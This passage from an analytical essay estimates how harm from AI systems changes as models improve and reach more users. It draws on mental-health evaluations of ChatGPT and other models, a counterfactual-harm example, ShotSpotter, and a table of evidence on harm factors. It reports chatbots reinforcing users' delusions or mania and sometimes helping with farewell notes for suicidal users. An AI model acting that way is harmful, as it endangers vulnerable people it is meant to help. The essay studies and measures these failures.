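OpenAI did not publish the number of bad replies. It estimated that after it updated GPT-5 and added other safeguards in October 2025, replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in real use. Mental health professionals compared replies to 630 difficult conversations and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The corresponding reduction for psychosis, mania and similar problems was 39%.

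The next table starts from 100 bad replies before the update and allows for 1.5 times as many users.

| Estimate | Reduction in rate | Bad replies after the audience grew |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, real use | 65% | 53 |
| Suicide and self-harm, expert review | 52% | 72 |
| Psychosis and mania, expert review | 39% | 92 |

By all three estimates, there are fewer bad replies than before, though audience growth cancels most of the smallest improvement. The experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, so even what counts as a bad reply is uncertain. Some replies that break OpenAI's guidelines probably do no harm, while others might contribute to a death.

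On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met the guidelines 27% of the time and the October version 92%. Both were versions of the same model, so greater capability probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement. In between, OpenAI had worked with more than 170 clinicians to train the model for such conversations. A leading model could therefore fail most of the test until its developer decided to work on the problem.

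Outside researchers have found a similar improvement in several companies' models. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Language models played 157 users in crisis, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 kinds of behavior. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and they almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it.

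About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, when GPT-4o was its main model. The audience has since grown 2.4 times, so the rate of harmful replies would have to fall by 58% to keep their number level. A fall from 75% to 31% would be enough, and the range for the newest models extends to both sides of 31%. Whether growth has outrun the improvement could thus depend on which new model people use. (Transluce chose many difficult cases, so these percentages are far higher than the rates in ordinary use. It also tested the old models through their APIs rather than in the apps where people had used them.)

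Models still help with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide, and sometimes with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that they aren't good at noticing distress behind such a task. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on other research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but often failed to refer people to help. Transluce found that newer models refer people to help more often than older ones. Both findings can be true if the older models rarely did so.

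Differences between new models matter because users can't easily see them. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations about subjects such as learning, health and relationships. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart in how often they did something helpful, but 38.6 points apart in how often they avoided something harmful. People who choose a model for its helpfulness could easily pick one that also does more harm.

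### Harm that a better model avoids

The harm formula counts the damage from an AI system's failures, but not what would have happened without the system. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor, read a bad website or done nothing. A better model that replaces a worse one, or helps people who would otherwise have had no help, can reduce the total harm people suffer even while the harm from its own failures grows.

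In a hypothetical case, the two measures move in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 people with a certain medical problem make a harmful decision if they have no AI to ask. An old chatbot raises that number to 100, and a new one lowers it to 50. Because the new chatbot is better, 3,000 people consult it, compared with 1,000 for the old one. The number of harmful decisions among users therefore rises from 100 to 150. But without any chatbot, those 3,000 people would have made 240 harmful decisions, so the new one prevents 90.

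Greater reach increases net harm while an AI system is worse than what people would otherwise use, and reduces it once the system is better. Whatever the average effect, some people may gain while others lose. For example, a chatbot might help people who have no doctor but harm people who would otherwise have called theirs.

Researchers rarely measure what would have happened without the AI system. None of the mental health studies above shows what distressed users would have done without a chatbot, and most of Hoffmann's cases lack a comparison with the officials or doctors who made the decisions before. One exception is an evaluation of ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, which the Chicago police introduced in 2016. It found that ShotSpotter led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and made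 fewer arrests when they arrived. This could happen even if every alert was correct, so a test of the system's accuracy would have missed the harm.

Developers learn from what goes wrong, so the damage from early failures is still the relevant figure when the aim is to learn from them. The comparison with people's alternatives matters more for deciding whether to release a system.

### The evidence on each factor

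Taken together, the evidence on adoption, access, checking and errors points in different directions for different factors.

| Factor | Direction as capability rises | Strength of the evidence | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | Up across generations, but not reliably among models on sale at the same time | Strong for the trend, weak for the cause | Users of each model, and bystanders it affects |
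| Uses per person | Probably up | Weak | Uses per person before and after an upgrade |
| Failure rate | Down for the same task, with many exceptions | Fairly strong in tests, weak in ordinary use | Error rates in real use, measured by outsiders |
| Share of failures uncaught | Probably up where people used to check carefully | Moderate for automation in general, weak for capability itself | How many errors people catch with a weaker and a stronger model in the same job |
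| Severity | Up when a system gets more access | Moderate | Losses from each incident, with a record of the system's access |

The claim that failures become more severe as capability rises is easiest to defend for agents, because they can do damage directly. Rare disasters need separate treatment because they can happen even if a model has very few users. The evidence on whether more failures go uncaught is more mixed, since automated checks can make up for some complacency and hardly anyone checked search answers in the first place.

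Total harm from chatbots' answers to factual questions may well have fallen during 2026. If the number of faulty answers in ChatGPT dropped by 43%, the product of the uncaught share and severity would have had to rise by about 75% for harm to stay level. That could happen if people began to trust ChatGPT with much more important decisions, but there is no direct evidence of a change that large. This counts against strong recoupling for this use, at least over a short period.

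For agents, total harm has almost certainly risen with capability. In early 2023 very few people let a language model run commands or change files on its own, so the harm from such actions started close to zero. Since then, agents have gained users and access, and their supervisors have checked fewer individual actions. Lower failure rates have slowed the increase, but they can't have reversed it from such a low starting point. It is not known whether agents also prevent enough human error to make up for the damage.

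There is too little evidence to identify a trend for systems that institutions impose. A government that replaces a crude algorithm with a better model could harm fewer people, or it could harm more by using the model for many more decisions. Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reports with detailed information about the system involved. Such reports would be more useful if companies and agencies also had to disclose how often they used each system, how many errors they caught, and which model they had used before. Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 in search was a good opportunity to collect such data, but outsiders could only measure the error rate on test questions and estimate the number of answers.
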